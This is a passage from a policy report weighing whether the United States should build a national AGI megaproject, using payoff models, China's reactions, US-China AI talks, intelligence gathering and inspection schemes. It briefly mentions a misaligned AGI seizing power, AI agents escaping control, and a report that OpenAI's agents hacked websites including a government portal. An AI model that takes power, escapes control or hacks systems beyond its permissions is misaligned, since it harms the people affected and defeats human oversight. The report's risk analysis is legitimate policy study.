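Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed. Rivals would need to be able to follow each other's progress through published tests, disclosures about new models and estimates of computing power. Kreps admits that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its work could fall behind one that hides it. A secret project like the original Manhattan Project would not meet this condition, though an open one like Apollo might.

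She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so going faster could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. If AGI is only two or three years away, a megaproject could save months at best, and merging the laboratories might take just as long. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is part of the danger because competitors cut corners. He also warns that a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

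Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause a spiral. Her argument is a good reason to publish test results and show foreign governments what an American programme is for, but it is a weak reason to hurry.

### What has China done so far?

Export controls provide the best evidence of how China reacts to American technology policy. They are an imperfect guide because they aimed to slow China down, whereas a megaproject would aim to speed up the United States. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip company, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. The United States tightened its controls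 on 2 December 2024, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

The ban on the metals was almost certainly retaliation, because only a day separated the two decisions. China's spending on chips is harder to attribute to the controls. In May 2024 it set up a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), but this was the third such fund, and China had created the first in 2014, eight years before the controls began. American pressure probably made self-sufficiency more urgent, but it can't have been China's original reason for pursuing it.

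Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington relaxed its export controls. Perhaps it wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did, or perhaps the controls had persuaded it never to rely on American suppliers again. If the second explanation is right, cancelling a US megaproject might not stop China from racing once the project had provoked it to start.

None of these reactions amounted to a race for AGI. That is mildly reassuring, although the controls also denied China many of the chips it would need to race.

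The Genesis Mission, with its comparison to the Manhattan Project, looks like a better test. It may have strengthened Chinese interest in general AI, but there is no good public evidence that it caused the line on general AI in China's new Five-Year Plan, which came out four months after Trump signed the Genesis order. A Chinese vice minister had used almost the same words in March 2024, before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended an American AGI programme. China's AI+ policy, which came out in August 2025, three months before the Genesis order, already promoted AI for science.

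Even if China hardly reacted to a programme for using AI in science, it might not ignore an American project whose declared purpose was to reach AGI before China did.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Their evidence for the first claim includes ChinaTalk's debate from early 2025, so it doesn't independently confirm ChinaTalk's conclusion. The second claim is a prediction, plausible mainly because Chinese officials already describe AI as an arena of rivalry between major powers. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington's decision to allow H200 sales doesn't look like that of a government determined to race. Beijing therefore hasn't yet had to react to a consistent American effort to race.

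### Would the companies provoke China anyway?

Defenders of a megaproject can argue that American companies already do most of what might alarm Beijing. They say openly that they want to build AGI, and they spend far more than their Chinese competitors. The Politburo's interest in general AI followed ChatGPT by only a few months. The timing doesn't prove that the companies changed Chinese policy, but the article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, shows that products from private American companies worry the Chinese security services.

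Beijing may also know a good deal about what the companies are doing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading US laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them through spies or hackers. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, which comes from a report arguing for much tighter security. If it is true, putting the same researchers under government management might reveal little that China didn't already know.

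This is a good objection to blaming a Chinese race entirely on a megaproject. F should include only the provocation that the project adds. Suppose the companies alone have a 30 per cent chance of pushing a hesitant China into a race, and a megaproject would raise this to 50 per cent, adding 20 points. If the harm from a provoked race is 50, F is 20 and break-even is 44 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the project added 40 points. The chance of a real race, p, should also be somewhat higher, because it must include any winnable race that the companies are likely to provoke.

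But a government project would probably alarm China more than the companies do. The companies sell their models around the world, and Chinese laboratories learn from them. A secret state project would not share its best systems, and the armed forces would probably be among the first to use them. Under the Commission's proposal, the project would openly aim to win a race and its suppliers would have the highest defence priority, so Chinese officials could hardly dismiss that aim as marketing.

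How much a US project alarmed China would depend on its design. Guarding laboratories, building power stations and paying for wider use of AI would give Beijing much less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues recommend going further and sharing the results of safety research with China, because the United States would also suffer if China lost control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington did this even though it didn't trust Moscow, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb could have killed Americans.

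## What else would be lost if the United States built and China were not racing?

Even if China didn't react at all, the United States could lose a chance to cooperate with Beijing, time to make AI safe, some of the checks on its own government, and a lot of money to a false alarm. In the base example, these losses total 10 units (F), against 25 for a missed race (M). The country could recover from the wasted money, but it might never recover from an AI catastrophe or a permanent concentration of power. A fairly small increase in the chance of either would make F as large as M.

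### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before 2026 the two governments had agreed on very little about AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both sides announced an official dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), says only that the two countries need to work together on developing and governing AI.

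When Xi visited Washington that September, he and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two accounts otherwise nearly match.

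Both also lack detail. The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and ways to stop cyber and biological weapons from spreading to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

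Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Nine days later, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

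The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi wants a global body to set rules for AI, a proposal he promoted a year earlier, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. By late 2026, there was a promise to talk, a channel without operating rules and an unexplained pledge of joint guardrails.

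### Would a megaproject end the talks?

Beijing has kept talking despite a good deal of American pressure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a new US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, criticised closed and exclusive groups but said the two governments were still in contact, according to China News Service's report on her briefing, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). American limits on chip sales didn't prevent the meeting either.

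China has broken off talks before over a smaller provocation than a megaproject would be. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended talks on climate change.

A megaproject could instead give Washington more to bargain with. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). If he is right, a longer lead might bring better terms, and Washington could offer to slow the project down or share its results. But a lead gives the United States no bargaining power if its president won't trade any of it away, and Trump drew the opposite conclusion from Bessent. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says that "when you're leading,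 you don't open it up to each other".

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, doubts that talks will achieve much. He recalls that in earlier meetings the American experts wanted to discuss safety while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls, and he expects Beijing to put catching up first. His account also suggests that chips are what China most wants from the United States, and Washington can offer or withhold them without a megaproject.

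The Cold War offers a better precedent for building first and bargaining later. In 1979 NATO decided to put new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles began to arrive in 1983, but in 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated this class of missile on both sides. A megaproject might lead to an agreement in the same way. However, the treaty came four years after the walkout, and AGI could arrive sooner than that. An agreement also couldn't eliminate the knowledge of how to build AGI the way the treaty eliminated the missiles.

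McGuire's doubts should reduce F less than they seem to. F covers only the cases where China isn't racing or couldn't win, and a government that isn't racing has less reason to use safety talks to catch up. Suppose that in those cases the talks have a 10 per cent chance of producing an agreement worth 50 units to the United States, and that a megaproject would halve that chance. F then rises from 10 to 12.5, and the break-even probability from 29 to 33 per cent. If the chance were 40 per cent and the project ended the talks, F would be 30 and the break-even probability 55 per cent. The first example seems closer to the situation in December 2026, since the two governments have agreed on so little.

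### Five routes to catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI would raise several catastrophic risks at once. They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm, and they describe five ways in which AI could cause one:

- An AGI whose goals conflict with human values takes power.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
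- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one disruption after another, until society can't recover.
- People hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems because their competitors do, until humans no longer have control.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each of the five had a 3 per cent chance of happening, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. Giving every AGI the right goals would remove only the first danger, lowering the overall chance to about 11 per cent. If haste raised all five chances to 4 per cent, the overall chance would be about 18 per cent.

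The dangers may not be statistically independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could make misuse more likely, presumably because an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant. All five dangers would also exist if private companies built AGI, so F should include only what a megaproject adds.

The risk they examine most closely is nuclear war. AI could expose submarines and missiles to attack and shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. Even the belief that an enemy could do these things might undermine deterrence. China could therefore become more dangerous because it feared what an American project might produce, even if it had no AGI programme of its own. The Shenzhen pledge on human control might help prevent hasty decisions, but it wouldn't make submarines harder to find.

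### Less time for testing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the effect of haste with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI is within the range of capabilities the developer can handle. Safety research extends that range, and testing shows how close the AI is to its limit. But tests are useful only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, and stopping would be hard for a project whose purpose is to finish first.

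If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Suppose thorough tests take six months. If a new model comes out every eight months, researchers have the results two months before the next one, but if racing cuts that interval to four months, they get the results two months after the model has been replaced.

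Advocates of speed reply that researchers need very capable AI to study before they can learn to control it, and that AI could do much of the research. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, researchers could do the same amount of work in half the time. But they would need enough computing power, which competitors are tempted to spend on making their AI more capable. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on controlling AI and reportedly broke that promise, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They add that better technology alone can't prevent misuse, war or a gradual loss of control. Those dangers also call for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is.

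### What their payoff table implies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a payoff table for two countries, which they revise three times as they add arguments. The points below are one country's payoffs. This report adds the last column, which is calculated by applying the break-even formula to their numbers and treating the rival's choice as fixed.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Break-even chance that the rival races |
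|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None: always race |
| Adding catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None: always race |
| Adding doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |

Only the last revision makes holding back the better choice at a realistic probability that the rival is racing. In that version, racing against a cautious rival scores 2 points less than holding back, and holding back against a racing rival scores 1 point less than racing. Holding back is therefore better until the probability that the rival is racing reaches the break-even point of 2/(2 + 1), or 67 per cent.

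Almost everything depends on the extra 2 points for cooperation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely that cooperation is. They have in mind enforceable agreements on safe development, along with joint work on safety methods and on preventing misuse. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk about some of this. If the benefits had an even chance of appearing, holding back together would be worth 4 points on average and break-even would be 50 per cent. If they had a one in ten chance, break-even would be 17 per cent. (These percentages treat a rough ranking as if it were exact.)

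In another respect the table understates their case. They deduct a point for catastrophic risk when both countries race but not when one races alone, although they argue that haste is dangerous in itself. A false alarm often means that the United States is racing alone. If they also deducted a point for that case, racing alone would be worth 2 in the final version, and break-even would be 75 per cent.

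### Would one project be more careful than several companies?

The best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that American companies are already rushing. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories reported similar incidents. A laboratory that pauses to investigate such an incident may lose customers to its competitors. A single national project would have no American competitor, so it could stop after a bad test result. It could also guard its models better, and its safety researchers could share methods that companies now keep from each other.

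Pooling the companies' chips would let the project be more cautious. By the estimate used earlier, merging five equal laboratories would let them work about 2.2 times as fast as one does alone. The project could instead keep to the pace of a single laboratory with a fifth of its chips and use the rest for safety research. Suppose this made the project 3 units safer than the companies, and that money and disruption account for 6 of the 10 units in F. F would then be 6 minus 3, or 3, and break-even would fall to about 11 per cent even if M stayed the same.

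A project ordered to beat China would be under pressure to use those chips for speed instead. Someone who wants a national project because it would be more careful should want it whether or not China is racing, and should be reluctant to call it a race.

The Apollo programme shows that a government project can be both hasty and careful. In January 1967, after NASA had been hurrying to reach the moon by the end of the decade, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test. NASA then flew no astronauts for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still got to the moon first. Its lead was large enough to allow a pause, but it paused only after the deaths. An AGI project might not survive the first accident serious enough to make it pause.

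A secret project would probably also have fewer outside checks. Customers, government testers and independent researchers can examine the companies' public models and find faults the developers missed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account. The government would also have to inspect its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated those jobs in 1974, because critics thought the agency was too lenient with the industry it was supposed to build up.

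Whether centralising AGI development makes it safer depends mostly on what the government tells the project to do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a race and attached no safety condition, so its version would probably be more dangerous than leaving the work to companies. A project with a fixed budget for safety and outside inspectors who could stop the work might be safer.

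### Who would control the AI?

A national project would put the most capable AI under a single chain of command headed by the president. AGI could free an American president, just as it could a Chinese dictator, from needing soldiers and officials to obey him. Today, a president who wanted to use AI against political opponents would need help from companies, any of which could refuse, and rival companies' systems might expose what he was doing. If those companies were merged into one project, only its staff could refuse, and AI might eventually replace many of them.

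Secrecy would make the mistake harder for anyone else to notice. Very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned what it was for only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945. The multiyear contracts in the Commission's proposal would also weaken Congress's yearly budget vote, one of its main ways to control the project.

Private companies could concentrate power too. If one of them built a superintelligence well before the others, its chief executive might gain as much power as a president would, but a president at least has to face elections, courts and congressional committees. So if one company were about to get far ahead, government control might spread power more widely than leaving that company alone. But while several companies are close together, as they were in 2026, merging them into a government project would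 probably remove more checks than it added.

### Money and the wider use of AI

The direct cost is the easiest loss to measure and probably one of the smallest. Judging by Chessen and Martell's comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the project would cost about $100 billion a year, or roughly $750 for each American household. Four technology companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, so the project would add about 15 per cent to that. If the government cancelled it after five years, it would have spent $500 billion. The country could still use the power stations and data centres, but the chips would lose most of their value within a few years.

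Diverting chips and engineers from other work could cost more than the project. If the project's orders had the highest defence priority, as the Commission wants, hospitals and factories that needed the same chips to run AI would have to wait. If this delayed some of the gains from wider use of AI by one year, and those gains were worth 1 per cent of gross domestic product, or about $300 billion, the delay would cost about three times the project's annual budget.

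This would be especially unfortunate if the Chinese government weren't racing to AGI, because it would then probably be following its AI+ policy and putting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. The United States would have moved people and chips away from the actual competition. Advocates can answer that AGI would improve the economy far more than today's models, so reaching it sooner would make up for the delay. That is plausible if the project succeeds quickly, but not if the merger slows the laboratories down.

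Building more data centres could also be unpopular. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited data centre growth in the November 2026 midterm elections. A crash programme would need to build data centres quickly, perhaps over local objections.

### Which losses could the United States recover?

If Congress learned after a few years that China wasn't racing, it could cancel the project and try to repair the damage. But it might not stop, just as the Manhattan Project's leaders didn't when the German threat disappeared. Even if Congress did cancel the project, some losses would be much easier to repair than others.

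| Loss | Could the United States recover it? |
|---|---|
| Public money | Partly, by reusing power stations and data centres |
| Slower spread of AI | Mostly, within a few years |
| Talks with China | Probably, unless AGI arrives before they resume |
| Time for safety research | Yes before a catastrophe, perhaps never after one |
| Checks on the government | Only while Congress, courts and voters can still enforce them |

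The wasted money alone is unlikely to make F as large as M. It would have to add 15 units to F, which would make the waste 15 per cent as bad as China getting to AGI first. Few people who fear a Chinese victory would think the waste was that bad.

A permanent loss could make F and M equal much more easily, because the project would create much of the same danger whether or not China was racing. If the danger were the same in both cases, each unit of it would add 1 to F and subtract 1 from M. An extra 7.5 units would make both 17.5 and put break-even at 50 per cent.

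Suppose the project raised the chance of a permanent American autocracy by 5 percentage points, and Americans considered that as bad as a Chinese victory. That would be 5 units. If the project also raised the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point, and extinction were five times as bad as a Chinese victory, that would add another 2.5 units. Nobody has measured either increase. The danger of an accident seems harder to avoid than the danger of autocracy, because the project's whole purpose would be to hurry. Congress could do a good deal to limit a president's control over the AI by writing strict rules before the work began.

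## Can the United States wait, prepare or learn more before it commits?

The United States can wait before it commits to a megaproject, though perhaps only for about six months if AGI is three years away. It could wait longer if it used the time to prepare. So instead of building now or leaving AGI to the companies, Congress could prepare, watch for specific signs that China is racing to build AGI, and start the project only if those signs appeared.

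### What would better information be worth?

Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He later said that he would have done nothing for the American bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the remark from a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*. Information is valuable when it can change a decision, as knowing that Germany would fail would have changed Einstein's.

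Suppose the chance of a real race is 40 per cent, and F and M are 10 and 25, as in the base example, where building doesn't provoke China. Building now is worth 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 10, or 4. If Congress could find out for certain without delay, it would build only in a real race, which would be worth 0.4 × 25, or 10. Certainty is therefore worth up to 6 units, the expected loss from a false alarm.

Real intelligence is less reliable. A warning system might, for example, report a race in 80 per cent of the cases where there is one and in 20 per cent of the cases where there isn't. A warning would then raise the estimated probability of a race from 40 to 73 per cent, and no warning would lower it to 14 per cent. The break-even probability is 29 per cent, so Congress should build only after a warning. That policy is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 25 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 10, or 6.8.

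A worse system could be useless even if it were free. If it detected 60 per cent of races and gave false warnings 40 per cent of the time, the absence of a warning would lower the chance of a race only to 31 per cent. Congress would therefore build with or without a warning.

The value of a warning also depends on what Congress believes beforehand. The 80 per cent system could change the decision only if Congress's initial estimate was between about 9 and 62 per cent. Waiting has a downside only for people who already think the project is worth building, because anyone whose estimate is below break-even wouldn't build today anyway.

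### How long could Congress wait?

If China really is racing, a project that starts later will do less good. Suppose the delay cuts M from 25 to 20. Waiting for the warning is then worth 5.2, which is still better than building now. If the delay cuts M to 15, waiting is worth 3.6, and building now is better. The two choices are equally good when M is about 16.

In the earlier merger example, if AGI is three years away, a project has to start within 19 months to be of any use. Suppose its added effect falls steadily from 30 percentage points today to zero at that deadline. M then reaches 16 after about five and a half months, so the warning has to arrive by then. If AGI is ten years away, Congress could wait about two and a half years.

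Five and a half months is short, given that Americans took two and a half years or more to correct their errors about the German bomb, the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons. Waiting makes sense only if somebody is using the time to find out whether China is racing. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report by mid-February 2027, which would be soon enough, but its announced subjects don't include that question.

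### How could Washington find out?

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for gathering intelligence on a rival's progress towards AGI. She asks how to make a government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The project she describes would have a division to track Chinese AI by monitoring data centres' electricity use, checking how well export controls work and how many chips smugglers get past them, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. It could also pay think tanks to study public sources.

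She would keep this division strictly separate from the teams building AGI, perhaps in the Defense Department, because the builders might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. This would avoid the conflict of interest that General Groves had on the Manhattan Project. But her plan assumes the project already exists. To help Congress decide whether to start one, the division would have to be set up before the project and report to people whose budgets didn't depend on the decision.

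Electricity and chips show how large a Chinese project might be but not what it is for, since a data centre training an AGI looks much like one running a popular chatbot. Researchers' movements are better evidence of its purpose, because rival companies would have no obvious commercial reason to send their best people to the same site.

Tests of Chinese models take weeks rather than years, and they measure what China can do, which is at least as useful to know as what it intends. In the running example, there is a 60 per cent chance that China is racing and an even chance that it could win if it were. Building now is worth only 0.5. The best policy would be worth 4.5 if Congress first learned for certain whether China was racing, and 5.5 if it instead learned for certain whether China could win. Evidence about capability is also usually easier to get, as long as China keeps releasing its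 best models.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising learned from 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. The facilitators concluded that people with access only to public information are likely to have a limited or mistaken picture of what is going on. They also saw teams steal each other's model weights or research secrets in nearly every game. These are recollections of a game, not observations of governments, but they suggest that Washington shouldn't rely on think tanks alone.

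### Could each side inspect the other?

The most direct way to learn whether China was racing would be to send inspectors, though China would want to inspect American laboratories in return. Mutual inspections could also support an agreement. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China declare all their computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and large training runs take place only where inspectors can watch.

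Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be tied into the rest of the economy, and that inspection has worked under these conditions before. Hastings-Woodhouse sees a difficulty that nuclear inspectors don't face. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces to tell them apart.

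Both could be right at different stages. If AGI needs an enormous number of chips in one place, inspectors could find the project by its size. If a smaller or more scattered project could build it, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. Engineers could build controls into the chips themselves, for example so that a chip runs only with a valid licence or can't join a large cluster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's estimate that such controls would take several years, and another proposal under which prototypes of a more flexible device might be ready after about 18 months of intense work. Neither would be ready in time for a decision due within six months.

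Even good inspections may become less effective over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it gets 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and these help less as the gap closes. But in the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause and research capacity doubles every year, so a follower that cheats after two years has four times the capacity and can catch up in under six months.

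As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause that Plan A calls for.

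These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to match it. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an agreement limiting both training and new chips would last longer than one limiting only training.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing companies and finds that, when the danger is high compared with the profits, each would stop if its rivals did. But if they can't reliably see whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will give up first. Two governments that can't inspect each other well could end up in the same position. Deception was common in the Intelligence Rising games even when the players had agreed to slow down.

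Washington and Beijing are a long way from any of this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included even the understanding about human control of military decisions, so inspectors would have no text to check compliance against. Joint work on verification methods would be easier to start than inspections. In 1988, while they were still enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment on using seismic instruments to check compliance with a limit on nuclear tests.

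### Can knowing more be dangerous?

Better information is useful, but it takes time to collect and may also make a disaster more likely. In two models of technology races, countries that learn they are close may cut corners to get ahead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ makes capability matter more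 to who wins, so a team gains less by reducing safety.

If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's level of safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and there is a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A team with a lead of 1 can afford to be completely safe. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

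| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because no team can then tell whether taking a risk would make the difference. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. If both capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks when they have similar capabilities. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot, but it can be safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

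Emery-Xu and colleagues change one assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is that the country with the higher score always wins. Because real research involves luck, a higher score in the newer model only improves a country's chances. The race's decisiveness is how much it improves them. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In an illustration that assumes high enmity, the result reverses at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a country with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and a country with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent.

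Decisiveness will probably rise as the route to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, scientists could forecast accurately how long the work would take, and governments had much more reason to hurry. If AGI follows the same path, the United States and China would be safest sharing information about their capabilities early, before either thinks a small lead will be decisive.

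The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap between rivals. After Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, whereas South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it.

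Discovering that a rival is far behind may not always ease tensions either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a country that is behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology if it isn't very capable or if the two rivals are only moderately hostile. Neither condition clearly applies to the United States and China.

These models are a reason to be careful about what the two countries tell each other, but a much weaker reason for Washington not to learn about China. Both assume that everybody is racing, so they leave out the possibility that China isn't, which would be the most useful thing for Congress to learn. They also don't cover one side secretly learning about the other. Washington could share evidence of danger without revealing how close it was to AGI, for example by showing Chinese scientists how an AI model had escaped its controls. Abraham and colleagues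 expect governments to keep accelerating until common knowledge of the global risks allows them to coordinate.

### What could Congress prepare now?

The best preparations would be useful whether or not China was racing and wouldn't frighten Beijing much.

| Preparation | If there is a real race | If there isn't | How threatening it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the laboratories | Makes it harder for China to win by theft | Protects models from criminals and other states | Slightly |
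| More electricity | Lets a project grow quickly | Powers factories and homes | Hardly at all |
| Options to take over data centres | Save months of building | Cost money but do little | Very, if the military holds them |
| Legal plans | Save months of argument | Cost little | Slightly, if they are general |
| Published triggers | Make a fast start easier | Help to prevent a false alarm | Depends on the wording |
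| Research on inspections | Could help to end the race | Could help to prevent one | Not at all |

As insurance, the government could buy options on data centres, paying cloud companies for the right to take over part of their capacity at short notice. The companies would go on renting that capacity to customers until the government used the option. This would be much cheaper than buying the chips.

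The legal plans matter because the government's powers are uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that under the Defense Production Act the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government could use the act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, which would in practice nationalise the work but not the companies. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but people dispute whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. It would be better to settle that dispute before a warning comes.

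Preparation could also make the merger less disruptive. If the laboratories worked at half speed for four months instead of a year, the project would overtake a separate laboratory in about six months instead of 17. If AGI were three years away, the project could then usefully start as late as about 30 months from now, instead of 19. After a six-month wait, M would be about 19 instead of 15 or 16. Waiting for the warning would be worth 4.9 units instead of 3.8, before subtracting any losses from preparing. Preparing and waiting would therefore be better than building now if those losses were less than 0.9 units.

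Congress should also prepare to stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants risk limits that would automatically halt it if crossed, and a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid the next stage of training. She also wants detailed plans for several crises. For example, if the project paused because its AI was too dangerous, the government would tell China about the pause, offer evidence of the danger that China could check, and try to negotiate a treaty. A staged project could also continue past each checkpoint only if there was still good evidence that China was racing to build AGI, a rule the Manhattan Project did not have for its own rival.

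### Which signs should start the project?

A trigger is an event that Congress agrees in advance to treat as a reason to start. For example, the law could require a vote within 30 days if the intelligence agencies found that China had reserved a large share of its chips for one laboratory, or had moved leading researchers from several companies to a secret site.

The more harm a false alarm would do, the stricter the trigger should be. Suppose there are two such signs, each as reliable as the 80 per cent warning and independent of the other. If F is 10 and there is no delay, starting when either sign appears is worth 7.4, and waiting for both is worth 6.2. The looser rule does better because it detects more races and false alarms do little harm. If F is 30, because a false alarm would provoke China, the looser rule is worth only 3.1 and the stricter one 5.7. Someone who worries about provocation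 should therefore want more evidence before the project starts, as well as a higher probability.

Publishing the triggers would also force Congress to decide, before it got frightening news, what would change its mind. Qian points out that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Better intelligence would be a waste of money if no result could reassure Congress.

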